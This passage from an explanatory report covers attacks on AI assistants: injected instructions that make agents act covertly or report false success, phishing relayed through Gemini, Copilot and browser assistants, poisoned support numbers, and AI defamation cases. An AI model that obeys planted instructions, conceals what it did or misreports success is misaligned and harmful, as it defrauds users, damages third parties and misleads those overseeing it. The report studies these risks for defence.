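| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.8% | 38.5% | 80% | 89% |

Task Shield blocked attacks well, reducing their success rate to between 4 and 20 percent. But the attacks that got past it were more likely to stay hidden than attacks on an undefended agent. For GPT-4o mini and Llama, the last column is based on fewer than 50 successful attacks per model.

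Lee and colleagues found that the final reply tends to describe whatever the agent did last, so concealment did not require the model to invent a cover story. In 2,087 successful runs of older attacks, most covert runs had returned to the user's task before replying, while most overt runs had stopped after the attacker's task. One older attack succeeded against Llama in 32.1 percent of tests, about as often as the new one, but stayed hidden in only 2.6 percent.

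The covert rate can understate how many attacks users would miss. One attack makes the agent recommend a particular hotel, and the researchers present a reply containing that recommendation as overt because the user had not asked about the hotel. A real traveller might take it as advice. But a hidden attack can still arouse suspicion by making the answer worse. Under the new attack, Qwen's success at the users' own tasks fell from 89.7 to 35.1 percent. All four models are also older.

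A public competition tested some stronger models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took a harmful action and its reply gave no sign of it. In one, the attacker had to get the agent to mark an email about an urgent contract deadline as read and leave it out of a summary of urgent messages. In other scenarios, the agent had to give a false justification, such as presenting a destructive command as routine maintenance.

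The contestants succeeded 8,648 times, including at least once against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The contestants could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for, so a real attacker would usually find it harder.

### Can users check for themselves?

Guests can catch a false confirmation by checking their booking page, but only if it shows a record that the model did not write and they look at it before the damage is done. A hotel manager might reasonably expect guests to check an expensive booking, and a careful guest would.

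| What the assistant tells the guest | What would show that it is false | When the guest would probably look |
|---|---|---|
| "I have cancelled your booking." | The booking page | When the charge appears |
| "I have moved your booking to Friday." | The booking page | On arrival |
| "The night porter will let you in at 2 a.m.; I have told him." | Nothing the guest can see | At a locked door |

A false confirmation makes users slower to check whether the action happened. Someone who reads "Your booking is cancelled" assumes the job is done, whereas an error message would have led them to look for another way to cancel. The lack of a confirmation email could warn them, but a missing email is easier to overlook than one that arrives.

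Users of more capable agents often have a log of every step, but Dziemian and colleagues consider these logs too long and complex for people to inspect effectively. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) notes that checking an agent's work can take longer than doing the task, and that users may respond by checking less. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) reports that users struggled to know whether a task was complete. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) adds that an agent may continue to act on an undetected error, so a late check can leave the user with several mistakes to undo.

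The strongest evidence for the manager's view comes from Advani's telecom conversations, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. False success made up only 3 percent of failures there, compared with nearly half in airline and retail. Advani warns that telecom may differ in other ways and that one such setting cannot establish the cause. The coding sessions are also partly encouraging, because developers caught thousands of false reports. But Tang and colleagues could count only those a developer noticed and mentioned, and developers have the code in front of them and the skill to test it.

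A hotel guest has neither advantage. The hotel could help by having its booking software write every confirmation, with a reference number that the guest can look up. The hotel would also have to tell guests that a message from the assistant alone is not a confirmation, and to do this outside the assistant's replies, because a manipulated model could tell them the opposite there.

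## Phishing passed on by a trusted assistant

Phishing is fraud in which someone poses as a trusted organisation to get passwords, card details or money. In a phishing relay, the assistant passes on the fraudster's message as its own advice. Unlike a false confirmation, which harms guests who then do nothing, a relay harms guests who follow that advice.

At the hotel, it could happen like this:

1. A guest asks the assistant what other visitors thought of the breakfast, and the software fetches the poisoned review.
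2. The model summarises the reviews accurately. It then adds that the guest's card payment has failed and that they should ring the payments desk, and gives the attacker's number.
3. The guest rings the number. Whoever answers asks for the card details and for the security code that the bank has just sent.
4. The attacker uses them to take the guest's money.

The assistant cannot move money, but the guest can, and the attacker only had to reach the guest.

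Criminals also use language models to write phishing emails that they send themselves. In a user study in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants rated such emails as somewhat more realistic than examples associated with the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body (4.17 against 3.77). Those emails still come from an outsider, while a phishing message relayed by an assistant comes from a source the user chose to consult. The relayed message does harm only if somebody believes it, whereas an image that loads automatically can leak data without the user doing anything.

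### Why the message may seem genuine

Many people have learned to distrust security warnings in emails. *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH*, a March 2026 report from the security company Permiso, argues that nobody has trained them to distrust an assistant's summary panel. When a model repeats an attacker's warning, the warning appears in the assistant's usual layout and tone, often directly below an accurate summary. Permiso calls this "trust transfer".

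The user is also less likely to be suspicious. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are You Sure?* that people who receive an unexpected email ask "Is this safe?", whereas people who have given an assistant a task ask "Is this done?" The hotel guest has asked for help and receives the instruction to ring the payments desk as part of it.

Mail filters may not help, because they check the incoming email and not the summary a model later writes. A filter that checks only links, attachments and visible wording can miss a hidden instruction in an email that otherwise looks like ordinary business prose.

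A manipulated model can also reassure a user who has doubts. In one test, Greshake and colleagues injected instructions for a chatbot to persuade the user to reveal their real name without raising suspicion. The chatbot asked a researcher posing as a journalist about their work, obtained a name and then recommended a link with a personal access code. When the researcher asked what the link was, the chatbot described a private community that could help a journalist's career. The injected instructions set the goal but did not specify any topics or persuasion techniques. A criminal who sends phishing emails would have to answer such questions personally or set up a chatbot to do it.

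### From Bing Chat to Gmail

Greshake and colleagues published the first demonstrations of phishing relayed by an AI assistant in 2023. They hid instructions in a web page and opened it in Microsoft's Edge browser, where Bing Chat could read the page from a sidebar. The instructions were to convince the user that they had won an Amazon gift card and had to verify their account to claim it. Bing Chat did so, and added on its own that the offer would soon expire.

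The researchers thought the attack might be more dangerous in a subtler form, where the chatbot answers the question normally and includes the malicious link among its suggestions for further reading. The link doesn't seem out of place, because the chatbot's ordinary answers contain links too. These tests showed that an attacker could steer a real product, but not whether other people would click, because the researchers played the users themselves.

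The best-known case involved Google's Gemini, which can summarise emails in Gmail. Figueroa (2025) published another researcher's finding in *Phishing For Gemini* on 10 July through 0DIN, Mozilla's reward programme for reports of AI flaws. An attacker hides an instruction in an email as invisible text. The recipient sees a normal message and clicks "Summarize this email". Gemini then adds to its summary what looks like a warning from Google that someone has compromised the recipient's password, with a telephone number to call.

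The email needed no link or attachment. Figueroa rated the social impact as moderate, because an attacker could send the email in bulk but needed each recipient to request a summary and act on it. Researchers had reported similar attacks on Gemini in 2024, and Google had published countermeasures, but the technique still worked.

Google said it had updated its models to recognise such instructions and block phishing links, according to Android Authority's *Beware! Research shows Gmail's AI email summaries can be hacked* (2025). This demonstration used a telephone number instead of a link, so of these two measures, only recognising the hidden instruction could have stopped it. Google also said it had not seen the trick used in real attacks, according to Android Central's *Turns out Gmail's AI email summaries aren't as secure as we thought*.

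### The same email in three Copilot windows

Permiso found a similar weakness in Microsoft Copilot in January 2026. Its researchers tested three ways of summarising an email and got different results:

- The "Summarize" button in Outlook detected an obvious injection and refused to produce a summary. With a longer and more natural email, it sometimes gave a normal summary and sometimes let traces of the injected text through.
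- The Copilot chat pane in Outlook was usually more cautious, but it followed the hidden instructions in some email programs.
- Copilot in Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat program, was the most likely to give a normal summary followed by the attacker's text.

Users see all three as Copilot, so someone who gets a refusal in Outlook may try again in Teams and receive the false alert there.

In some tests, Copilot also looked up the user's recent Teams messages and put their content into the attacker's link. Clicking the link could send that content to the attacker. A rule against sending data to outsiders would not necessarily prevent this, because the assistant only reads messages the user is allowed to read, and the user's click sends them out. Permiso cautions that the result depends on the user's permissions and the company's other protections.

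Microsoft reproduced the problem within five days of the report and finished distributing a fix on 11 March. STAR Labs' *M365 Copilot* (2026) records a severity of 7.1 out of 10 and no known exploitation.

### Browser assistants

A browser assistant answers questions about whatever page the user has open, so an attacker can reach the user through a web page instead of an email. *HashJack* (Simonovich, 2025) showed that this can work without altering the page. A web address can end with a "#" followed by text that normally tells the browser which part of the page to display. The browser does not send this text to the website, but some browser assistants included the whole address in the model's prompt. An attacker could therefore add instructions after the "#" in the address of a real bank's website. The bank's server would receive a normal request and return the genuine page.

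When the user asked about the bank's services, the assistant could answer with a false support number or a link to a fake login page. Both attacks worked in Perplexity's Comet, Microsoft's Copilot for Edge and Google's Gemini for Chrome, though Edge asked for confirmation before opening a link and Chrome often turned the link into a Google search. Neither measure applies to a phone number that the user dials. The same instructions did not work in OpenAI's Atlas or Claude for Chrome.

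Simonovich tested six kinds of attack, and only one, the automatic theft of account data, required the assistant to take an action for the user. That attack worked only in Comet, which can act by itself. The other five relied on text and worked to some degree in all three products, so removing Comet's ability to act would have stopped only the data theft.

In May 2026, Permiso's *ChatGPhish* described how ordinary web pages can get ChatGPT to pass phishing links to users. The researchers added instructions to a software project's description on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and used Firefox's menu to have ChatGPT summarise the page. ChatGPT summarised the project correctly, then added a notice saying that someone had connected a new device to the user's account, with a link to click. The same method worked on a page about Kosovo that the researchers hosted.

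A second version put a QR code in the reply. A user who scans it opens the attacker's page on a phone, bypassing the computer's link checks and password manager. A password manager normally gives some protection by not filling in passwords on the wrong website.

Phishing passed on by an assistant can also get around a safeguard that asks the user for approval. The Hacker News (2026) describes WebPromptTrap, an attack on the browser BrowserOS. Instructions hidden in a legitimate-looking article shaped the AI's summary to trick the user into approving an authorisation step. BrowserOS has since fixed the flaw.

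### False support numbers in search answers

The cases so far are demonstrations by researchers, but scammers appear to have used a simpler method on AI search tools. In December 2025 the security company Aurascape announced through Business Wire that fraudsters were planting false airline telephone numbers on hacked government and university sites, popular blogs, YouTube descriptions and Yelp reviews. An AI search tool that collected these pages could then present a scam call centre's number as the airline's official line.

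The pages contain a false fact, repeated in a form that a search tool can easily pick up. They contain no instructions for the model, so this is not prompt injection, but the model is still manipulated in the sense that poisoned data steers its output. The traveller receives the same kind of advice as the hotel guest.

In Aurascape's tests, Perplexity gave a fraudulent phone number for Emirates, and Google's AI Overviews also gave false numbers. Gizmodo could not reproduce this in a quick test. The companies may have corrected the answers by then, or the attack may work only with certain questions. Google said it was strengthening its spam protection and advised people to confirm numbers with further searches, according to The National CIO Review's *AI Search Summaries Are Being Manipulated by Scammers*. A further search helps only if it leads to a source the scammers have not reached, such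 as the airline's own website, because another page from the same campaign would seem to confirm the false number.

### Whether a relay counts as a security flaw

Companies have disagreed about whether to treat these reports as security problems. Google closed the HashJack report as "Intended Behavior" with low severity. Bugcrowd, which handles such reports for Perplexity, first closed the report because it could not identify a security impact. Perplexity later rated the problem critical and fixed it, but its product was also the one that could send account data to an attacker. Microsoft also fixed the problem in its product.

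OpenAI at first could not reproduce ChatGPhish. It then marked a revised report as not applicable, and finally as a duplicate of an earlier one. No fix was apparent by 31 May 2026, according to eWeek's *‘ChatGPhish’ Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures* (2026).

Google's view of HashJack is defensible. The attacker has to get the victim to open a specially prepared address, and someone who can do that could send the victim to a fake bank website instead. But careful people check the address before they enter a password. With HashJack they would see the real bank's name there, and the false number would appear beside the bank's real page.

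Severity scores also tend to reflect what happens to data and systems. Microsoft's Copilot flaw is recorded as "information disclosure", with a high impact on confidentiality and a low impact on integrity (whether an attacker can alter information). Its score therefore mainly reflects the private messages that a link could leak. A reply that contained only a false telephone number would leak nothing and would probably score lower, even if someone who called the number lost their savings.

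### How often workplace agents pass on a phishing notice

The disclosures show that relays can work, but give little idea of how often. In October 2026, Guo, Liu and colleagues measured this in *Where You Inject Matters*, as part of a larger study of where attackers place their instructions. They built 30 long tasks for AI agents, including 10 office tasks that involved GitHub, the chat service Slack, the company wiki Confluence and the ticket tracker Jira.

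In the phishing test, the researchers planted an instruction in one of the four applications telling the agent to copy a notice, word for word, into a Slack summary and a Confluence page. The notice asked staff to verify their login details again and linked to a phishing page. If the agent obeyed, colleagues who had never seen the planted instruction would find the notice in their company's chat and wiki. A gate that allowed the agent to post summaries there would also allow one containing the notice.

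The attack kept the same wording and changed only in location. Afterwards, a program checked the applications for the notice. The rates below are for GPT-5.4 and count only runs in which the agent had read the planted instruction.

| Where the instruction was | Agent copied the phishing notice | Highest rate among four other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Comment on GitHub code | 23% | 3% |
| Slack message | 17% | 7% |
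| Confluence page | 9% | 0% |
| Jira ticket | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.4 was more likely to pass on the phishing notice than to follow the instructions in any of the other attacks, which were to delete database records, leak query results, both close a ticket without approval and invite an outsider, or blame a named engineer for a fault. This fits the idea that a model can resist harmful actions and still repeat harmful text, but it is not the whole explanation, because blaming the engineer also required only text and that attack rarely succeeded.

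Guo and colleagues call the differences between locations the "trust region effect". They use the term for a pattern in behaviour and do not claim to have measured anything like trust inside the model. The ranking of locations is tentative. If each combination of ten tasks and three document positions ran once, each location had about 30 runs, and 23 percent would be about seven successes. In a separate set of 1,440 runs on one task, with all five attacks combined, the rates were 6.9 percent for Slack, 5.8 for GitHub, 4.1 for Confluence and 1.4 for Jira, with overlapping margins of error.

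The model mattered far more than the location. Across all five office attacks, including phishing, the success rate was 65.3 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 21.5 percent for GPT-5-mini, 3.8 percent for GPT-5.4, 2.6 percent for Claude Opus 5 and zero for GPT-5.6. Opus 5 resisted every attack in the study's other settings, coding and general tool use.

A low success rate for one fixed attack text does not guarantee safety from an attacker who adapts. Guo and colleagues trained another model to write better injections and tested them on GPT-5.4 in general tool-use tasks. Three standard attack texts never succeeded, but the trained attacker succeeded in a third of 30 test cases. When attacks on GPT-5.4 failed in this kind of task, the agent openly rejected or flagged the injected instruction only 33.2 percent of the time. It usually just ignored the instruction, so most failed attacks went unreported.

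### Do people follow the link?

No published experiment appears to have compared how many people follow the same harmful link with and without an assistant, so the claim that an assistant makes phishing more effective is an inference. Simonovich writes that success is "far higher than with traditional phishing", but tested only products, not people. *AI Email Summaries Create a New Phishing Attack Surface* (Underhill, 2026) reports a similar observation from a Permiso researcher about how convincing the false alert became inside Copilot. That is the impression of an expert who already knew the alert was false.

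Several experiments have tested similar situations. Li and colleagues gave 303 people realistic tasks, such as choosing a candidate from CVs, with the help of an agent that the researchers had secretly compromised. Only 8.6 percent noticed that anything was wrong, and 2.7 percent correctly identified the attack, although 75.3 percent had said they were confident they could recognise AI risks. Technical experts often did worse than others because they followed the agent's process closely and paid less attention to its output. Security warnings often increased people's trust in the agent, but they worked better when they interrupted the task and made checking easy.

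This is good evidence that people fail to notice when an agent is compromised. But the scenarios included hidden actions and biased recommendations as well as deceptive messages, and the study was designed to measure how vulnerable users are, not whether the same message would have fooled fewer of them in an email.

*I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (Lit, Crowder and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people act on a chatbot's harmful advice. Fifteen people set up a work computer with help from a security chatbot. The chatbot gave good advice for the first three tasks, then switched without notice to a model trained to give bad advice for the last two. Eight people followed all the bad advice and four followed some of it. Participants were most willing to install several antivirus programs at once, because the chatbot's false reason matched what they already believed. They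 were more suspicious when it told them to leave the disk unencrypted or the screen unlocked.

The group was very small, and the participants had no internet access, so they could not look anything up. They may also have felt that following the chatbot was part of the test. Still, the study shows people weakening a computer's protection because a compromised chatbot told them to, which is the step a relay depends on.

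*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) offers similar but indirect evidence about trust in conversation. Participants exchanged messages with a person and with a language model posing as a person, both following a romance scam script, and trusted the model more. Both partners then asked participants to install an app, to test whether that trust could be exploited. The participants did not know that one partner was a model, so the study provides little evidence about how people would respond to a message from an openly artificial assistant.

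In the study of AI-written phishing emails, participants were less suspicious of emails that seemed to come from a credible sender, with a moderate correlation of −0.44. This suggests that people who regard their assistant as credible would also be less suspicious of a phishing message it relays. But some might find it odd to see a sudden password warning below the summary of an unrelated web page.

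Any estimate of the harm depends heavily on the missing number, which is the share of people who follow a false alert when an assistant passes it on. Suppose that 10,000 people ask an assistant to summarise a poisoned page and the attack succeeds in 4 percent of cases, so 400 people see the false alert. If 2 percent of them follow it, there are 8 victims, and if 20 percent do, there are 80. To find out which rate is closer, researchers could randomly assign people to see the same harmless test link in either an email or an assistant's summary, and count the clicks in each group.

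## False statements that damage a third person

Defamation harms somebody outside the conversation, whereas a false promise or a relayed phishing message harms the person who reads it. If the hotel assistant falsely tells a guest that the owner of the guesthouse next door was convicted of theft, the owner loses a booking and may never learn why. The guest is not harmed and may be grateful for the warning.

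The details of defamation law vary by country. In the US, a claimant usually has to show five things:

- A false statement of fact. "The owner has a conviction for theft" is one, while "the guesthouse is gloomy" is an opinion.
- Identification. The reader can tell whom the statement is about, even if it gives no name.
- Publication. Lawyers use this word for communicating the statement to anyone other than its victim, so a single guest is enough.
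- Fault. A private person generally has to prove at least carelessness. A public figure has to prove "actual malice", which means that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was true.
- Harm, such as lost business or distress. Some states presume harm when the accusation is grave enough.

No court has yet found that an attacker caused a chatbot to defame someone. The disputes below appear to involve ordinary errors, although Google has argued that one claimant's evidence came from manipulated questions.

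### How victims find out

Late in 2024 Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, noticed that customers were cancelling contracts. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, former customers said they had searched Google and read that Wolf River had settled a lawsuit by the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. No government had ever sued Wolf River. The company blames AI Overviews, the summaries that Google's AI writes above ordinary search results. Its complaint alleges that the summary cited several sources, none of which contained the accusation.

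One Wolf River customer ended a $150,000 contract even after the chief executive had explained that the claim was false, according to *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026), from the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy. The company puts its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million and its total damages at between $110 million and $210 million. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota's state courts because Google had asked to move it too late, and did not rule on the libel claim. According to the blog, the case is much stronger than earlier ones because Wolf River is apparently not a public figure and has evidence of lost sales.

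Wolf River found out because its former customers told the company. The guesthouse owner may never find out, because a traveller who reads about the supposed conviction and books elsewhere has no reason to contact the owner.

On 6 August 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replied to a user of the social network X with a list of organisations that it said depended on state money. The reply said that Campact, a German campaign group, got a large share of its funding from the federal government. Campact denies receiving any state money. Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI* notes that the group learned of the statement because anyone on X could read the exchange. If Grok had given the same answer in a private chat, Campact would probably never have seen it.

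### A libel with one doubtful reader

Mark Walters, a US radio host who campaigns for gun rights, sued OpenAI over an answer ChatGPT gave one journalist. The journalist, Riehl, had asked it to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group that both men had ties to. ChatGPT wrongly reported that Walters was accused of embezzling the foundation's money. Riehl was suspicious at once and found within 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

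A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI on 19 May 2025. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the order at length. The court gave three separate reasons:

- No statement of fact. Riehl had seen ChatGPT invent things before and had read OpenAI's warnings. The lawsuit was also newer than the information ChatGPT had. A reasonable reader in that position would not have taken the answer as fact without checking it.
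- No fault. Walters offered no evidence of what a careful publisher would have done differently. He argued that releasing a product known to invent things was careless in itself, but the court replied that this would make OpenAI liable for every error no matter how hard it tried to prevent them. As a public figure, Walters also had to prove actual malice. OpenAI's expert testified that its efforts to reduce errors led the industry, and Walters did not contest this.
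- No harm. Walters conceded that the answer had cost him nothing.

Goldman's blog calls the case so weak that it offers only limited guidance. Riehl was an unusually well-informed reader, and the ruling might have gone differently if ChatGPT had given the answer to an advertiser who then dropped Walters's show.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires personal data to be accurate, so a person can complain about a false statement without showing that anyone else read it. In March 2025 the privacy group noyb helped a Norwegian man, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, make such a complaint to his country's data protection authority. When Holmen asked ChatGPT about himself, it described him as a convicted murderer of two of his own children and mixed in some true details about his family. Companies cannot complain on this basis. In a case about two publishers, the Munich Regional Court, LG München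 I (2026), held that the regulation protects only natural persons.

### Do readers know that chatbots make mistakes?

The Georgia court's first reason, that readers who have seen a warning cannot reasonably take an AI's answer as fact, has become a standard defence. A commentary from AEI, a Washington think tank, welcomes the result because it rewards AI companies for disclosing their products' faults. According to Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025), Walters had argued in his brief that OpenAI was like a neighbourhood gossip who says "I don't know if this is true or not, but" and then repeats the rumour. Goldman's blog points out that if warnings are enough to defeat liability, there is little point in bringing such suits.

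James Keene, a former FBI operative, sued Google in Illinois, alleging that AI Overviews described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. Google told the court in January 2026 that ordinary users would not believe that AI Overviews convey facts, according to Law360's *Google* (2026). In September the judge let part of the case proceed.

German courts have rejected the defence twice. In September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court ordered xAI to stop repeating the claim about Campact (LG Hamburg, 2025). It held that users do not discount a statement merely because an AI wrote it. Grok described its answers as based on facts, which would lead users to give them extra weight. The court also held that xAI had adopted the statement as its own by presenting it on Grok's account. The order was interim and made without a hearing, and xAI had submitted nothing to support the claim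 about Campact's funding.

The Munich court gave fuller reasons in May 2026. When someone typed the name of a publisher's online shop, Google's search box suggested adding the German word for "fraud scheme". The AI Overview then answered "Yes", described the firm as known for dubious practices, listed its supposed tricks and advised readers what to do. It cited a law firm's article that warned about other companies and did not mention this one. Google argued that users know they should not trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court compared the summary to a newspaper headline, which can defame someone even if the article corrects it, because many people read only the headline. It added that AI summaries would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for them if users had to open every link before relying on them.

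This seems right for search summaries, which people read to avoid opening the links. The defence fits better when the reader, like Riehl, had specific reasons for doubt. Wolf River also lost a customer after telling that customer directly that the claim was false, which suggests that a warning doesn't always remove the harm. A disclaimer in the hotel's terms may limit what its customers can claim, but the guesthouse owner never agreed to those terms.

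### What a complaint changes

Proving fault is difficult when nobody at the company chose the sentence. Reason's *The A.I. Defamation Cases Are Here* describes two ways the law professor Eugene Volokh thinks a claim could succeed when the statement is on a matter of public concern. A private figure can show carelessness and actual losses, which is roughly Wolf River's case. Anyone else has to show that the company knew the statement was probably false. The most direct way to make the company aware of this is to complain and demand a correction, which Walters apparently never did.

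Robby Starbuck, a US filmmaker and activist, first sued Meta over its AI's statements about him, and Meta settled in August 2025. His later suit against Google lists 22 answers that its AI tools gave from August to October 2025, including claims that several women had accused him of sexual assault and that he had shot a man in the leg. Google does not contend that any of this is true. In December 2023 and February 2024, Starbuck had objected publicly to earlier false answers. Google's legal department also received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025, shortly before the first listed answer.

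In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Adams (2026) of the Delaware Superior Court refused on 24 July 2026 to dismiss the suit, as Google had asked. To prove actual malice against a company, a claimant has to show the state of mind of the people responsible for the publication. Google objected that its legal department was not responsible for what the AI generated and that Starbuck had not disclosed what his letters said. Adams replied that the lawyers might be among the people who police the AI's answers, and that the letters might have identified the same false claims. At this stage a Delaware judge asks only whether the claimant's account is possible, so Starbuck still has to prove his. The judge also put off the question of Google's warnings because nobody had yet shown which users saw them.

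The judge applied the same low standard to publication. Starbuck described two people who had asked him about such claims, but did not name them. He also relied on a response from Google's AI stating that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google pointed out that he was asking the court to believe an AI he called a habitual liar. Adams allowed the figure for now, though there is little reason to trust it, since a chatbot does not normally have a record of what it has told other people. Unlike the Georgia court, the Delaware court did not require evidence that any reader believed the accusations.

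Keene also says that Google did nothing effective after he complained. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), his amended complaint of 14 October alleges that false answers continued until at least late September, including a June answer that he was in prison in North Carolina. The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025) reports that Wolf River's executives tried Google's own correction tools without success.

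In Munich, notice mattered less because the publishers wanted an order to stop, not damages. German courts can issue such an order against whoever directly caused the harm, without proof of fault. The judges were willing to consider that Google might have to check a summary only after a complaint, but the publishers had complained by letter, email and online form. A search eight days after their first letter still returned much the same accusations. Google wanted the duty limited to obvious violations, as it is for ordinary search results, but the court refused because Google can compare its summary with the pages it cites without contacting anyone. The order carries a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. It is not final, and Google said in June that it would appeal (Foo, 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*).

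Unlike a newspaper, which can withdraw an article, a model writes a new answer each time somebody asks, so a correction has to work for questions nobody has asked yet. The Munich case suggests that this is sometimes possible, because later summaries told readers not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company that had a similar context.

### The dispute over Section 230

An American AI company may have a defence even if the statement was false and the company was careless. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. For example, a review site is not liable for a libel in a customer's review. The protection does not cover information that the service helped to create or develop.

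Opponents of immunity for AI companies argue that a model creates content itself. According to Wolf River, no website had reported a lawsuit by the attorney general, so Google could not attribute the claim to another author. In a remark during a 2023 Supreme Court argument, which is not a ruling, Justice Neil Gorsuch similarly suggested that AI-generated text goes beyond selecting or digesting other people's content and so lacks protection.

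Supporters of immunity reply that a model builds its answers from other people's writing in response to a user's request. Search engines have long shown automatic extracts from web pages, and a faithful AI summary of a page is not very different. Supporters also fear that without immunity, companies would refuse to answer any questions about real people, even when they could give accurate and useful answers about a politician's record or a builder's court cases.

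The argument for Section 230 immunity is stronger when the model accurately repeats what a page contains than when it invents an accusation. The libel cases have done little to settle whether immunity applies. Google did not include Section 230 among its three grounds for dismissing Starbuck's suit, and Walters lost for other reasons. Courts may make more progress in disputes about advertising. *Bouck Could Make It Easier to Sue Tech Companies* (Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, 2026) discusses a case about platforms that give advertisers generative AI tools.

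The European Union has comparable protections for companies that host or find other people's content. The Munich court held that Google could not use them, because the AI Overview was Google's own content.

### When the user is the only reader

Suppose a user spends an hour getting the hotel assistant to write that the guesthouse owner is a thief, and shows the answer to nobody. The hotel has arguably published the accusation, because someone other than the owner has read it. But the user pressed for the accusation and has even less reason than Riehl to take it as fact. The hotel was hardly careless towards the owner, and the owner has lost nothing. If the owner heard about the accusation and complained, the hotel would learn only that a determined user can get the assistant to make it. The hotel would have much more reason to act on a complaint that an ordinary question produces the same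 answer.

There is no publication if the only user who sees the statement is the person it is about. This matters for evidence because many victims test a chatbot by asking it about themselves. Their screenshots show what the model can generate, but not that anyone else has seen it. The defendant can also reply that the questions were loaded. Starbuck relies on a statement by Google's AI that it had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people like him, and Google suggested that manipulative questions had produced the statement. Adams would not assume so before seeing the evidence. A claimant who saves the whole conversation, and not just the worst answer, can better rebut the suggestion.

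### When the user publishes the screenshot

A user who posts the accusation online publishes it to everyone who sees the post. Attributing it to the hotel's assistant is generally no defence, because a person who repeats a libel is responsible for it too. A user who knows that the accusation is false also meets the standard of actual malice.

The hotel is in a better position. The owner could argue that the hotel should have expected users to share the assistant's answers, but the person who shared this one also manipulated the assistant into giving it. A complaint to the hotel cannot remove a post from somebody else's website, but it can help because the hotel's log would show how the user obtained the sentence, which a cropped screenshot leaves out.

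Grok both writes its replies and publishes them under its own name. If a user coaxes an accusation out of it, xAI publishes that accusation to anyone reading the thread. In the Campact case, the Hamburg court held xAI responsible for whatever Grok wrote on its account, but nobody argued that the user had manipulated Grok. A German court can order a company to stop making a statement without finding the company at fault, so manipulation might not prevent such an order. It would matter more if the victim claimed damages.

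### When an outsider plants the accusation

An outsider could hide text in a hotel review that makes the assistant tell every guest who asks about nearby places that the guesthouse owner committed fraud. The attack may often fail, since GPT-5.4 seldom obeyed a planted instruction to blame a named engineer. But guests who hear the accusation did nothing to prompt it and have no reason to doubt it.

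The outsider wrote the lie and intended guests to read it, so the outsider is a publisher and clearly at fault, but the owner has to identify that person first. The hotel is arguably a publisher too, because its assistant made the accusation in the hotel's name. In the US, the owner, as a private person, could try to show that the hotel was careless. The hotel would reply that a criminal had manipulated its software. The owner could answer that a hotel assistant has no need to discuss the neighbours' criminal records, and that the hotel could have prevented it.

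In some ways the hotel could defend itself more easily over a planted lie than over an invented one. The Munich court relied heavily on the fact that the cited pages did not contain the accusation, which left the publishers with no other author to sue. A planted lie does have another author. The court also expected Google to compare the summary with its sources, but that check would not catch a planted lie, because the lie is in the source.

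Under Section 230, the wording of the hidden text would matter. If the text says that the owner committed fraud and the assistant repeats this, the hotel can argue that somebody else provided the information. If the text only tells the model to discourage guests from staying at the guesthouse, and the model makes up the fraud accusation, the hotel's software has supplied the defamatory part.

Notice matters most in this example because once the owner complains, the hotel can search its reviews and delete the hidden text. If the model had invented the accusation, there would be no source text to delete. As with a planted promise, the hotel's defence is weaker if it leaves the text in place after the complaint. But the owner can't complain without first hearing about the accusation. If 1,000 guests receive it and 2 percent of them would otherwise have spent $600 each at the guesthouse, the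 owner loses $12,000 in bookings but notices only that the season is quiet.

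## Persuasion and steered advice

Suppose a parent of two small children asks the hotel assistant whether the hotel would suit the family. A rival has posted a review containing a hidden instruction for the model to favour the resort across the bay. The assistant replies that some guests have complained of street noise, that the pool has no shallow end and that the resort has a children's club. All of this is true, but the reply leaves out that 36 of the 40 families who reviewed the hotel enjoyed their stay.

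This reply contains no false promise, false confirmation, fraudulent link or accusation. A program that checked each sentence against the hotel's records would find no errors.

### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, defines persuasion as any influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does. Rational persuasion offers facts and reasons openly and lets the person weigh them. Manipulation bypasses or weakens the person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. Deception is manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief.

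Manipulating a model is different from manipulating the person it talks to. An attacker who steers the hotel assistant has manipulated the model, but the model might still give the guest a fair argument for the resort. A hotel could also instruct its own assistant to frighten guests into booking early, in which case the assistant would be manipulating guests without any attacker being involved.

The reply about street noise manipulates the parent even though every sentence is true, because the parent assumes the assistant chose its facts fairly. David Rand, who worked on two of the main studies of AI persuasion, makes the same point in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026): "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission."

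Akbulut and colleagues also distinguish harm in the process from harm in the outcome. The parent might have a lovely week at the resort, but the assistant would still have interfered with the decision, and the hotel would have lost a booking. The EU's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm, so it probably would not cover a family's choice of hotel.

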